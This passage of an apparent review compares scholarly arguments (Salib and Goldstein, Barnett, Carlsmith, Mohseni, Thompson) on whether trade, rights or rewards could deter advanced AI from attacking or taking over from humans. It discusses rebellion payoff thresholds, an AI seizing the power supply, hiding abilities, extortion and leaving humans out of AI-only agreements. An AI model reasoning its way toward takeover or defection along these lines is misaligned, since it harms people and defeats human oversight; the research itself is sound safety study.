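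Ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, are small enough for courts to enforce. In the model, a surprise attack that destroys the other side brings 5,000 but ends the trade. Each exchange gives both sides 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the attack would have brought.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if discounting is very light. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 the model gives an attacker. For trade to be worth more than attacking, exchanges would have to be large, or so frequent that the AI hardly discounted from one to the next. The model also sets the attacker's total at 5,000 even if the AI has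 already earned more than that by trading. If the AI could keep its past earnings, only the trade still to come would restrain it.

For trade to restrain a dominant AI, people's work would have to stay valuable to it. Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Whether an AI would gain from hiring people depends on what it is short of. If it lacks chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. If it lacks energy, people use up the energy it wants. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

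They also set aside AI systems strong enough to reliably overpower humanity, so Mohseni agrees with them more than it might seem. He replies that rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and the gains from trade disappear as the AI becomes independent. Comparative advantage shows only that people add something, not that their contribution is worth more than the resources they need. A law could protect people after that point, but someone would have to enforce it. If the enforcer were another AI, people's protection would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

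*Against Coercion* (2026) extends the proposal to superintelligence and considers the objection that such an AI might join the agreement while weak and leave later. One of its answers is that AI systems would stay because the agreement also protected them from each other. That gives them a reason to keep an agreement among themselves, but they could leave people out of it.

Some critics worry that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts regularly balance conflicting human rights and could do the same with AI rights. Salib and Goldstein would themselves withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction. An AI could use privacy to hide new abilities, and unlimited copying could quickly upset the balance that makes trade attractive.

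### Too unimportant to harm

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports the same rights, along with some controls. He expects the first AI agents with goals of their own to be too weak to take over. An AI with roughly human abilities that wanted paperclips would risk deactivation if it stole them, but could buy them openly if it were allowed to own money.

His most distinctive argument, made in the discussion below the post, is that as people lose influence to AI that no longer needs them, they become easier to harm, but harming them also becomes less useful. Hunter-gatherers seldom get in the way of anyone's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, other people might have reason to fight them.

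People unintentionally harm wild animals by clearing forests. Barnett gives three reasons why AI might treat people better than that. People can negotiate and make agreements. They might enhance themselves to keep up with AI. And today's AI systems might support rules protecting less capable agents, because they could one day be less capable than their successors. But such rules could cover older AI systems and leave people out, which weakens the last reason.

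Steven Byrnes objects that people will get worse deals as they have less to offer. Barnett had relied on the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational opponents can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war. Byrnes replies that such a bargain may be extortion. In his extreme case, the AI systems offer people a painless death if they don't resist, and both sides prefer this to war. He also thinks human institutions work because most police and judges want to follow the rules, and he doubts that selfish AI systems would want to.

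Barnett accepts that extortion could happen but doesn't think it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed. He expects AI to create so much wealth that people could still retire comfortably. He acknowledges that he has not fully defended this view. With more wealth, an AI could be generous while giving up a smaller share of what it has, but in Mohseni's model a bargain can still leave people worse off than if there had been no interaction.

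Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI that can get all it wants without touching anything people have would have no reason to harm them, and they would keep their baseline. But an AI that wanted their land or energy could make them worse off without hostility, just by outbidding them. Hunter-gatherers have often lost land that farmers or miners wanted, though they did not threaten anyone's plans. Mohseni adds that people may also want the power to correct AI, which is harder to satisfy than a wish for a comfortable life.

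### Making cooperation the better option

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more limited proposal in an essay on controlling an AI's options. He argues that an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one. Developers can make rogue options harder to carry out, and also make cooperation more rewarding.

Suppose an AI would get 100 from a successful takeover, nothing from a failed one and 20 from cooperating. It rebels if it puts its chance of success above 20%. An extra reward of 15 for cooperating raises that threshold to 35%. This could deter an AI with a 30% chance, but one with a 90% chance would need an extra reward of 70. Carlsmith therefore thinks rewards are most promising for earlier, weaker systems. A dominant AI could also seize whatever people offered it without cooperating.

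Developers may not know what an AI wants. Carlsmith suggests saving copies of its weights so that people can work out its goals later with better tools and then reward it. Developers may also be unable to tell whether the AI cooperated, but they could reward something they can check, such as a report of misbehaviour that comes with its own evidence. Even legal protections given to every AI would favour cooperation somewhat, because a successful takeover would probably make them meaningless.

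The AI must also believe the offer. Researchers have made false offers to AI models in experiments, so a model has some reason to doubt new ones. Carlsmith proposes that developers make such offers through a special channel they never use to deceive. A small offer would satisfy an AI that gets most of what it values from a few resources, but one that always wants more may demand a large share of the world. Other AI systems planning a takeover could also offer the AI a better deal.

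Carlsmith avoids threats for moral and practical reasons. Making a threat means being ready to make things worse for someone solely to make them worse, and he thinks conflicts involving threats could lead to the worst possible futures. He is more willing to withhold a reward. If a plumber has tried to steal from you, for example, you can stop paying him without trying to hurt him. In this report's terms, Carlsmith accepts refusal but is very wary of sanctions. Mohseni, by contrast, advises people to preserve their ability to penalize an AI, since this would be their only leverage over one that no longer needed them.

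Carlsmith doesn't expect rewards to make an unaligned superintelligence safe, though they might still influence one that was partly aligned or had only a modest chance of taking over. He thinks people will probably need a mature science of shaping what AI wants by the time anyone builds superintelligence. He hopes that rewards and restrictions can get useful work out of weaker systems, including help in developing that science.

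### Where their predictions differ

In Thompson's model, a dominant AI would take less from people whose output fell sharply when it took more, and a patient AI would take less than an impatient one. Rights granted and promises made by people would matter little in this model, but a great deal on Salib and Goldstein's account. If two systems were equally capable, the one that could enforce contracts and keep its earnings should be less inclined to attack people, as long as it expected plenty of valuable trade.

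On Carlsmith's account, an offer would have more effect if the AI had good reason to believe it and if its goals took few resources to satisfy. Researchers could test this now by making models the same offer with and without evidence that whoever is making it has kept past promises. The offer should have less effect on models that think they could easily succeed without cooperating.

Thompson and Barnett disagree most about an AI that has no use for anything people make. Thompson's second and third reasons for restraint would not apply to such an AI, but Barnett expects it to have less reason to harm people than an AI that people could still obstruct. On Mohseni's account, the outcome depends on whether the AI wants people's land and energy.
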